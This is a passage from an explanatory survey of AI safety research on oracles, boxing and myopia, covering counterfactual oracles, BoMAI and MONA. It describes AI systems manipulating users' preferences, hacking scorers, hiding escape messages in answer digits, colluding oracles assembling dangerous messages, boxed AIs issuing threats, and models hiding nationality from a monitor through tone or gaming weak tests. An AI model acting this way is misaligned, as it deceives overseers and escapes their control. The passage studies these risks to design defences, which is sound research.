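They extend the usual Markov decision process so that the human's reward function can change, and so that the AI's actions can change it. Their simplest case is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Originally, Bob values each showing at −100. Once he believes the theories, he values each one at +100. The total for three showings depends on which Bob does the judging:

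| Who judges | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to letting Bob judge each showing at the time. Such a system has a reason to convert him if it expects at least three showings. The usual way of training language models on human feedback is closer to letting him judge at the end, because people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why such models flatter people or hide information from them. An oracle rewarded for its operator's approval has the same incentive.

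Letting the original Bob judge can trap people, although it looks safer. If Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the best policy is to keep him believing them and to convert him back if he changes his mind. This approach can also harm people by giving them what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

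They compare eight objectives. One is based on the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, so the AI can't help anyone develop better ones. Another, which they propose, allows influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. That rules out converting Bob, but leaves doing nothing as the only policy in his case. They conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

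The rewards alone may not be enough to determine whether influence is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. If Bob hated exercise until a trainer talked him into it and then loved it, many people would be glad the trainer had persisted. A program given only the rewards could not distinguish this case from the one with the conspiracy theories.

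People can help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could too. But that relies on judgement about particular cases, which is hard to put into an objective and which the oracle could try to influence. Unlike the designers of a tutor or a recommender, the designers of an oracle can also build a counterfactual oracle, which they reward only for unread answers.

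## Can rewards be arranged so that escape and persuasion earn nothing?

The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose usually shuts down before anyone reads its answer, like the safe but useless oracle in their one-question model. Occasionally, the system instead hides the answer from everyone and scores it automatically. The oracle can't predict when these "erasure events" will happen.

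Each episode has five steps:

1. An operator asks for the value of some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer *o*, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure event *E* occurs. Its probability ε might be one in a hundred.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, which ends its episode. Only then do the operators read the answer.
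5. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic scorer waits for the true value of *F* to appear in a source the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*_E *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic score, the expected reward is

E(*R*) = −ε[Var(*F* | *E*) + (E(*F* | *E*) − *o*)²].

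The vertical bar means "given". The forecast can't affect the variance or the expected value here, because the scorer counts it only when nobody has read it. The last term is the only one the oracle controls, and it vanishes when

*o* = E(*F* | *E*).

So the best answer is what the oracle expects to happen if nobody reads its answer, whatever the size of ε. In the earlier share-price example, if ε is 0.01, the honest answer of 3 has an expected reward of −0.21, compared with −0.70 for an answer of 10.

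The oracle no longer has a reason to choose *e*, the output that leads to its release. If people read *e* and let the oracle out, its reward is already fixed at 0. If an erasure hides *e*, it scores badly as a forecast. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so no path leads from the answer through its readers to the reward.

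The oracle still has a stake in whether an erasure occurs, though. Under the quadratic score, an erased answer usually earns less than zero and a read one earns exactly zero, so the oracle would rather be read. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general formula for proper scoring rules,

*S*_g(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*),

where *g* is any strictly convex function with a derivative *g*′. If *g*(*o*) = *o*², an honest answer expects a score of E(*F*)², which is never negative, and the oracle would usually prefer an erasure. Either preference gives it a reason to tamper with the random device, so designers have to protect that device as well as the scorer.

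The choice of *g* also matters when operators ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the oracle's expected scores for naming each outcome and honestly reporting its probability are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16. It would therefore name the least likely outcome, because the expected error is smallest there. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so it names the most likely outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that any increasing *g* of this kind works.

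### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody reads a forecast, run from 25 down to 0. Investors and customers react to a published forecast, so a company that would have made a profit of *p* instead makes

0.7*p* + 0.6*o*.

If a company would make 6 if no one read the forecast, the oracle's best answer is 6. Once people read that answer, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would be 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Operators who know how people react could privately work out that the profit will be 7.8, but if they publish that figure instead, the profit rises to 8.88.

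The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company as input, forecast that company's profit, and learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in episodes where people read the forecast. A perfectly trained network would be wrong by 0.3*p* in each read episode. If operators asked about all 26 companies equally often, its mean squared error in read episodes would be about 19.

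The experiment confirms the derivation, but it was almost certain to, because the network had no information about investors and so couldn't have planned to influence them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about what a system capable of manipulation would learn from the same rewards.

### Protecting the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Since nobody reads an erased answer, nobody would notice if the oracle had written it to corrupt the scorer. The oracle has few opportunities to do this with a single number, but more with text. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entrant suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum from some future period. A machine-learning model would score the answer by comparing the predicted posts with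 the real ones, and the entrant acknowledged that the oracle's text might attack this model.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) at first thought simple precautions would be enough. The computer would keep the oracle's answer in protected memory, obtain the true value independently, and calculate the distance between the two. Alex Turner objected that the computer is still a physical system that the oracle might affect. He thought making the scorer hard to hack has the same weakness as boxing, because the operators are still running a system that looks for ways around its restrictions.

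The discussion changed Dai's mind. As with Cohen and colleagues' agent, as long as nobody hacks the scorer, designers can't tell from a system's behaviour in training whether it is trying to give an answer close to the truth or to get a low error score. Even a system that tries to be close to the truth could leave the box and change the outcome to match its answer. The designers need a system that ignores any influence it might have on the outcome, and it isn't clear that training would produce one.

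Another commenter replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its error, doesn't optimise for hacking the scorer. On this view, the danger comes from inner misalignment, where a trained system pursues a goal different from its training objective. The design's incentives are then less of a worry, but it's still an open question what goal the trained system will pursue.

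Somebody else might also take over the scorer. In Dai's example, an oracle predicts that a hostile government or AI will control its rewards by the time its question resolves, so it might give an answer that helps its future controller. Questions that resolve within days leave less time for such a takeover than questions about the next decade.

### Asking again after an erasure

After an erasure, operators will still want an answer, so they will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Suppose the operators always asked a second oracle the same question and published its answer. For the company that would have made 6, the second oracle predicts the result if people read neither answer, which is 6. The first oracle predicts the result if people read only the second answer, which is 7.8 if we ignore the small chance of two erasures in a row.

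With a third oracle in reserve, the first would answer 8.88. As the operators add more oracles, its answer approaches 10.5, the fixed point that the design was supposed to avoid. With two oracles, the operators want E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected value when both answers stay hidden, but the first oracle gives them E(*F* | *E*₁).

Counterfactual oracles can affect each other's forecasts even if they don't answer in turn. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but takes into account that people will read the other one. With the same reaction as in the company experiment, each forecast must equal 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other, so both must be 10.5. Rubi and Johannes also point out that a single organisation could cause the problem by rephrasing a question and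 asking it again, since the new answer indicates what the erased one probably was.

One remedy is for everyone to use the same random device, so that an erasure hides all the oracles' answers together. Rival companies would have to agree to this, and each would have to trust that no oracle existed outside the arrangement. A reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested instead that each oracle assume people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very unusual world. If ε, the chance of an erasure, is one in a hundred, three erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, and an operator who keeps asking and gets nothing will probably behave strangely. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeated questions.

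### What people do when they see nothing

The oracle's accuracy also depends on what happens after an erasure. When a doctor asks whether a new treatment works, the oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer. Without a test, the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with.

Operators can sometimes solve this by making a commitment. In *Contest*, Armstrong considers a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. The funder has to keep the promise, because the oracle predicts what the funder will actually do.

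Another entrant proposed a much more open-ended question, which asked the oracle to predict a message from the operators to their past selves. The operators would promise that, after an erasure, they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could. It could contain scientific papers, warnings of disasters or winning lottery numbers.

The same entrant then pointed out that if a hostile AI took control during the week after an erasure, it could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would pass that message on to people in a world where the hostile AI didn't exist yet. This could happen even if the oracle had no goals, because it only predicts what the message would say. If the operators linked many such questions together, each message could quote the next, and an AI that arose decades later could influence the present.

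This is less likely because the hostile AI would have to spend resources in its own world to gain control of a different one, and the message would have to be long enough to be dangerous. The operators can also break the chain by not using any oracle for *N* days after an erasure affects a question with an *N*-day horizon. The entrant thought insurance could compensate customers for the interruption, since erasures would be rare. A hostile AI that arose during those *N* days could still send a message back.

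### Other things the oracle might want

The derivation assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. Switching it off doesn't guarantee this. An oracle that wanted later copies of itself to score well would have a reason to put an escape message in its answer, because people would read the message after it had shut down. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked whether Armstrong was just assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers supply the reward, so in theory they can make it cover a single episode, and can train the oracle in single episodes if it needs training. That leaves open whether training would produce a system that cares only about reward within the current episode, a property called myopia.

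Even a myopic oracle might be unsafe if it treats its own choices as evidence about what similar oracles have done. Another reader of *Oracle paper* described an answer that would increase every oracle's chance of release, perhaps by freeing one that would then free the others. An oracle considering this answer might reason that similar oracles have probably already given it, so one of them may be free and might release this oracle just before it shuts down. The answer wouldn't cause that release, but choosing it would make the oracle more confident that release was coming.

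Two counterfactual oracles that reason like this might also trade favours. Each could use the last few digits of its forecast to encode a program that would give the other the maximum score, with very little loss of accuracy. If people read one forecast and somebody runs the program before the other oracle is scored, the other oracle benefits. A shared erasure device would prevent this, since people would read both forecasts or neither. But an oracle that wasn't sure whether there were others that didn't share the device might still encode such a program.

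An oracle that considers only what its answer causes has no reason to do any of this, because it doesn't expect its choice to change what other oracles do. The design therefore depends on the oracle reasoning this way as well as having the right reward, and the reward alone doesn't determine how it reasons.

### Learning from rare erasures

Erasures are also the oracle's only source of feedback. If ε is one in a hundred, the oracle must answer about 100,000 questions to collect a thousand scores. In the meantime, an untrained oracle would give nearly random answers, and people would read most of them. One of these answers could persuade somebody to release it, but nothing in the rewards makes such a message more likely, and the chance of producing a persuasive argument at random is tiny. Designers can reduce that chance further by training the oracle on old questions before anyone reads its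 answers.

The zero rewards cause a more practical problem. Zero is the best possible quadratic score, so if a learning program counted episodes in which the answer was read as feedback, nonsense would get a perfect score 99 times out of 100. Updating the program only after an erasure, as in the company experiment, avoids this.

With these changes, the design looks a lot like ordinary machine learning. Dai describes it as supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) that continues while people use the system, with training examples chosen at random. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano explains that training data usually come from the past, so a system may learn patterns that later stop holding. But if the scorer randomly chooses which answers to check after the system has given them, and the system can't predict the choice, it can't distinguish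 training questions from the others and so can't learn to be accurate only in training. Christiano expects that less demanding methods would usually be good enough and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographic random numbers for this.

This guarantee applies only to what the scorer measures. A forecast of 6.0000417 scores almost as well as a forecast of 6, even if the extra digits carry a message to the reader. Rounding the answer would remove those digits and so reduce how much the oracle can communicate, which is the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle described below.

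### Erasing the answer only in a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a counterfactual oracle that never hides an answer from its real users. The system learns how the world works from observation and uses this knowledge to build a separate planning model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best describe the future of that imaginary world and shows that answer to people in the real one.

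Operators then don't have to give up any answers, and no outside scorer has to process them, because the system evaluates possible answers within its own planning model. Holtman's design is also meant for questions where a good answer should turn out false because operators act on it. For example, operators who ask what might go wrong want to hear about disasters they can prevent, but an oracle rewarded for predictions that come true would have an incentive to describe disasters they can't prevent.

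The drawback is that the system needs to know what happens when the screen is blank, but in the real world the screen is never blank. In the company experiment, suppose the company would make 6 without a forecast, and the system has seen many cases, all with published forecasts. Its records fit the formula 4.2 + 0.6*o* perfectly, but they don't include the profit without a forecast. If the system treated the absence of a forecast as a forecast of zero, it would get 4.2 instead of 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures provide the missing data.

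Holtman suggests using records of times when people asked about something else. If they asked about a different company and learned nothing about this one, the profit of this one shows what happens without a forecast. This works for questions that operators ask only occasionally, but less well if they ask every day or if the answers to other questions reveal much of the same information. A second oracle is also a problem for this design, because people in the planning model might consult it whenever they see a blank screen.

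The system must also keep its planning model separate from its knowledge of the real world, so that engineers can change one without changing the other. Holtman specifies an agent built this way. A neural network trained only to produce answers might not contain a separate model for engineers to edit.

### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle to a list *L* of answers that the designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The design doesn't try to remove the motive for manipulation, so the oracle might still prefer *e*, but *e* isn't on the list. To allow more general answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

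People always read the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. Suppose *L* is a list of shares and the question is which one will do best over the following week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of shares and *r*(*o*) is the chosen share's final rank. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 32 shares, the third best earns about 0.94.

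Investors hear the oracle's answer, so it may come true only because the oracle gave it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still best when it speaks. Suppose share A would rise by 8% and share B by 6%, and whichever share the oracle names rises by an extra percentage point. A does best whichever share the oracle names, since naming B would raise B's gain only to 7%. The oracle therefore names A, as a counterfactual oracle would.

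If being named instead adds five percentage points, naming B would make it rise by 11% and beat A. The oracle then gets full marks for naming A, B or any other share that would otherwise have risen by more than 3%. Its answer determines which of these shares wins, and its reward gives it no reason to prefer one over another. To avoid asking such questions, the operators need to know roughly how strongly people will react to the answer.

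The oracle can also answer questions that nobody could score directly. A funder could support both the project the oracle recommends and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgement to be entirely subjective. That makes the design more flexible, but gives the oracle a reason to choose projects that impress the judges, whether or not they are good.

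A short answer can still do harm. In the discussion of *Contest*, one participant imagined that a hostile AI was about to arise and that one option on the operators' list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle maximum reward, the oracle would recommend a different option. It would need only a few bits, because the operators had already written out the options. Designers therefore have to check what would happen if people followed each answer, as well as whether its wording could persuade anyone.

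### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

A list of answers short enough to be safe may be too short to be useful. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe. That allows 2⁵ = 32 answers, but their question has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from a safe list, but the combined message could be any of the 1,024 answers, and nobody has checked whether all of those are safe.

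If the operators can't tell whether the first half is right until they have the second, both oracles will be waiting for their rewards when somebody reads the whole message. Suppose each gets 0.9 if both give the honest half, 1 if their halves form a message that frees them, and nothing if the halves don't match. An oracle that expects the other to choose the dangerous half with probability *p* does better by choosing it too when

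*p* > 0.9(1 − *p*),

or about 47%. The oracles don't need to communicate. Two copies of the same program could expect each other to make the same choice, and both would do better by choosing the dangerous message if they could each identify the right half.

The same thing can happen with a single oracle if its reward depends on many questions, because it could spell out a dangerous message one safe answer at a time. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to settle each reward before they ask the next question. With 1,024 shares in 32 groups, for example, they could ask which group will contain the week's best performer, wait for the result and reward the oracle. They could then ask another oracle which share in that group will do best the following week. Neither oracle would gain from completing the other's message, as long as each cared only about its own question. But the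 operators would have to wait a week between answers, and by then the group might no longer contain the best share.

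## Can an AI be made to care only about what happens inside the box?

Settling each reward before asking the next question protects the operators only if the oracle is myopic, meaning it ignores later episodes. A myopic AI might also have no reason to escape, provided nothing it could do outside would affect its reward before the episode ended. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) around this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and developed the argument further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

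### A room with one door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator inside. At each step, BoMAI prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The room's only door stays locked until the operator presses a button. The button first ends the episode by giving BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then opens the door. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

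Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI earns 0.9 at each. If it persuades the operator to leave after step 40, it loses 60 × 0.9 = 54 points. If it waits until the episode is over and has her carry out a plan outside, it gains nothing, because it already has all the rewards it cares about. More data, faster computers or control over the world would come too late to increase those rewards.

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for the answers people read, whereas BoMAI's operator reads and rewards every answer on the spot. BoMAI therefore gets constant feedback and can work on tasks that no automatic scorer could judge, such as proposing a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues put a person in the room for this reason, not as a safety measure. But she has to choose the reward before the door opens, so it depends on what she thinks of the answer and can't depend on whether a forecast comes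 true next year. The design deals with manipulation much less well than with escape, because BoMAI still has a reason to influence her during the episode, perhaps with answers that are convincing but wrong.

BoMAI also learns from a human mentor, a different person who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than any human, but they offer that as speculation.

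### Rewards in silicon

BoMAI has to learn from experience what its rewards depend on, and it might learn the wrong thing. When the door opens, the rewards for the episode are already set, but they are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, which somebody could change later. BoMAI might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, she starts a process that eventually overwrites those numbers.

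BoMAI would have a reason to do this only if it believed that its reward was the number stored in memory, but it could instead believe that its reward was the number the operator typed. Experience can't show which belief is right as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, a point similar to one Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later made about reward hijacking. A causal influence diagram of the room has no path from the outside world back to the episode's rewards, but an agent with the wrong belief would plan as though there were one. Cohen and colleagues take this as a warning against inferring good behaviour from a reassuring diagram.

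### Penalising memory

Since evidence can't settle the question, Cohen and colleagues build the answer into BoMAI's starting assumptions. BoMAI considers an enormous list of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards from BoMAI's actions. Each program starts with a prior weight, which is how plausible BoMAI considers it before seeing any evidence. BoMAI updates the weights as it learns, and plans each episode using the program with the highest current weight.

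Every program has two working memories. One is limited to ℓ cells and is always available. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes, when it can't output rewards.

A program that equates reward with the number the operator typed only needs to keep track of the room during an episode. Once the episode is over, it can use the unlimited memory to work out what happened outside. A program that equates reward with the number eventually found in memory has a harder task, because it has to predict what the operator will do after she leaves, and fit that prediction into the limited memory, before it can output the reward.

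Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise the use of limited memory. In the 2019 version, a program's prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose the harmless program needs 1,000 cells, the harmful one needs 1,010, and they are otherwise equally plausible. With β at 0.9, BoMAI finds the harmless program about three times as likely. With β at 0.5, it is about a thousand times as likely, and with β at 0.1, ten billion times. Experience won't change these odds as long as both programs make the same predictions. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states as memory, because a designer could otherwise hide information there.

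### Does a harmful model need more memory?

The penalty helps only if harmful programs need more memory. Cohen and colleagues state this condition as the Space Requirements Assumption. They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. They assume that any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate one.

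The assumption is plausible, because modelling the room and the outside world should take more space than modelling the room alone. But it has to hold for every accurate program, including those that take shortcuts. A program might save a few cells by modelling the room slightly less precisely, and use them for a crude rule about what the operator will do afterwards. If it still predicted well enough, it would be a counterexample.

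Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that performed above the median and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. The widths were 8 to 24 for environments described by two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 for two environments with 24 variables.

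The trend fits the assumption, but the fourfold gap between environments of the same size suggests difficulty matters too. Programmers also choose a network's width for convenience, so the winning width may not be the smallest that would work. Cohen and colleagues present the check as preliminary and suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

### The theorem and its limits

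If the assumption holds, Cohen and colleagues can prove their Eventual Benignity theorem:

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model) = 1.

Designers can therefore make this probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β.

The proof starts from the fact that a wrong program can overtake the true one only if its predictions fit the observations better. There is at most a 1/*c* chance that the programs needing more memory than the true one, taken together, keep fitting the observations at least *c* times as well as it does. If the true program starts with more than a thousand times their combined weight, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of them is at most one in a thousand. Otherwise, BoMAI eventually settles on programs that need no more memory than the true one. The program it chooses also becomes arbitrarily accurate.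 By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate program that needs so little memory must be benign.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this will take. Until then, BoMAI might plan with a harmful world-model. Making β smaller could prolong this period, because a severe penalty also lowers the true program's weight relative to simpler and less accurate ones, so BoMAI may need more evidence to find it.

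Cohen and colleagues answer this informally. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this long before it understands the world well enough to make elaborate plans. They admit a reader may find this argument unconvincing.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If somebody had altered a stored reward, BoMAI's experience might favour the harmful belief. The room has to block every route by which information could escape, and Cohen and colleagues think a country or a large company could afford to build one. But nobody could run BoMAI itself, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, an idealised method for playing games that came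 long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. Applying BoMAI's design to a neural network would take new work, since a network doesn't choose its world-model from a list whose weights the designers can set.

### Threats and persuasion inside the room

An AI that doesn't care about the outside world might threaten to damage it. BoMAI could tell the operator that something terrible will happen unless it gets high rewards. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside.

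Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI would struggle to make the threat believable. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and she could defeat the threat by not letting what she has read influence anything she does outside the box. They add that a catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make.

Doing nothing is a good response to open blackmail, but it also means giving up the answer the operator went into the room to get. If BoMAI has given her a design for a drug, she may not know which parts of it are safe to use. BoMAI also has no reason to avoid harmful side effects. If two designs would impress her equally, it has no preference between them, even if one would do more harm outside the room.

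Cohen and colleagues also suggest two ways to make BoMAI's influence on the operator more useful. One is to put two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a question. Each has a reason to expose the other's bad arguments, and because both lose if the door opens early, neither gains by getting out to rig the debate.

The other is to reward BoMAI for making the operator better at forecasting. At the end of each episode, she reads a description of an event and enters her probability *q* that it will happen. BoMAI scores log *q* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Suppose BoMAI thinks the event has a 90% chance. Its expected score, using natural logarithms, is −0.69 if she enters 50%, −0.33 if she enters 90%, and −0.47 if she enters 99%. BoMAI's expected score is highest when she enters the probability it believes, so exaggerating to her would lower it.

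BoMAI has to proceed before it knows whether the event happens, so it uses its own prediction instead. It makes this prediction from a log of past events without considering its own actions, so it sees no way to improve its score by influencing the event. This version still needs the box, because outside it BoMAI would have a reason to replace the operator with something that forecasts better.

### When the training process looks further ahead

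BoMAI's designers specify exactly what it maximises. Developers of trained systems have less control, because training can favour results that aren't part of the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how this can undo myopia. They call an incentive hidden if a system would perform better by acting on it but wouldn't learn to, and revealed if the system would learn to with enough training. Changing the training method can reveal an incentive even if the loss function stays the same.

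The change they studied was population-based training, which trains several copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares the copies' performance, replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%, and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Even if each copy learns only from immediate results, the outer loop selects on performance that depends partly on the copy's earlier behaviour.

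In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best guess for both was zero. But if the program guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing zero gives an average total squared error of 2. Guessing just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the second, so the total drops to about 1.25.

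With ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero, because training adjusted each guess only to reduce the current error. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the program often learned to guess above 0.5. Guessing above 0.5 made the later problem easier, so copies that did this scored better when the outer loop compared them.

Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises it only in the next, so an agent that cares only about the current round should always defect. Some learning methods produced agents that cooperated even though the researchers had set the value of future rewards to zero. Q-learning, which tends not to learn to avoid interruptions, also failed some of the tests.

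Krueger and colleagues then simulated a recommender system whose users changed their interests in response to what they saw. Population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did, even at the same accuracy. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can make it worse.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step. If a copy makes its environment easier to predict, another copy benefits. The remedy worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

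Developers could create the same problem by choosing which models to keep. A company might train an oracle in one-question episodes and, every month, keep the version whose customers asked the most questions. The monthly choice would reward the oracle for making people dependent on it, even though no single episode would. Hudson has a similar worry about developers who keep the models whose forecasts came true. The tests were deliberately simple, so that a learner would be sure to act on any incentive that training revealed. They show that a myopic loss doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they can't measure how often ordinary product decisions have this effect.

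### Single steps with a longer view

A fully myopic system would be bad at tasks that take several steps, because the benefits of early steps often come only later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to solve this by having an overseer judge each step's long-term value, a method they called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that brings the most reward over all the remaining steps. MONA trains it to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

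*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for a strategy that its designers wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an agent might win its operator's trust and then use it to escape. Farquhar and colleagues use the test for control incentives from *Agent Incentives* to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current situation, reward and approval.

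They compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. With illustrative numbers, the choice at the first step looks like this:

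| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Later reward for code | Ordinary training counts | MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then sloppy code that passed them. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model also tried this trick during training but didn't learn it. As the table shows, this was because MONA gave the model no reason to move away from the tests it would have written anyway, not because it rewarded thoroughness. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they suspect that this affected what it learned.

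In the second setting, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide an applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, the model described her debts as very low relative to her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. The model's accuracy fell sharply when they switched other applicants' nationalities in the same way, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA model's accuracy didn't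 change, and was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

A boxed oracle could use the same trick to pass information to a later version of itself through text that looks harmless to a monitor. This may happen even without a penalty. When the researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, the ordinary model still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

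The third setting was a small grid in which an agent could push boxes into a hole. The agent earned a point for each box, but a camera ended the episode as soon as it detected one going in. An agent that planned several steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. A MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed to plan further ahead to finish the task. They could still find a planning range long enough to finish the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

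An experiment with auctions was inconclusive. Two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to find this strategy. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signalling through the size of their bids, but ended up competing under both training methods. Ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable multi-step strategy, at least in a setting as hard to learn as this one.

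### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy reacted to the tone and made more accurate decisions.

Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the rewritten application without knowing why the traders expected it to score well. Farquhar and colleagues instead recommend that the overseer approve an action only if she can see for herself why it should help.

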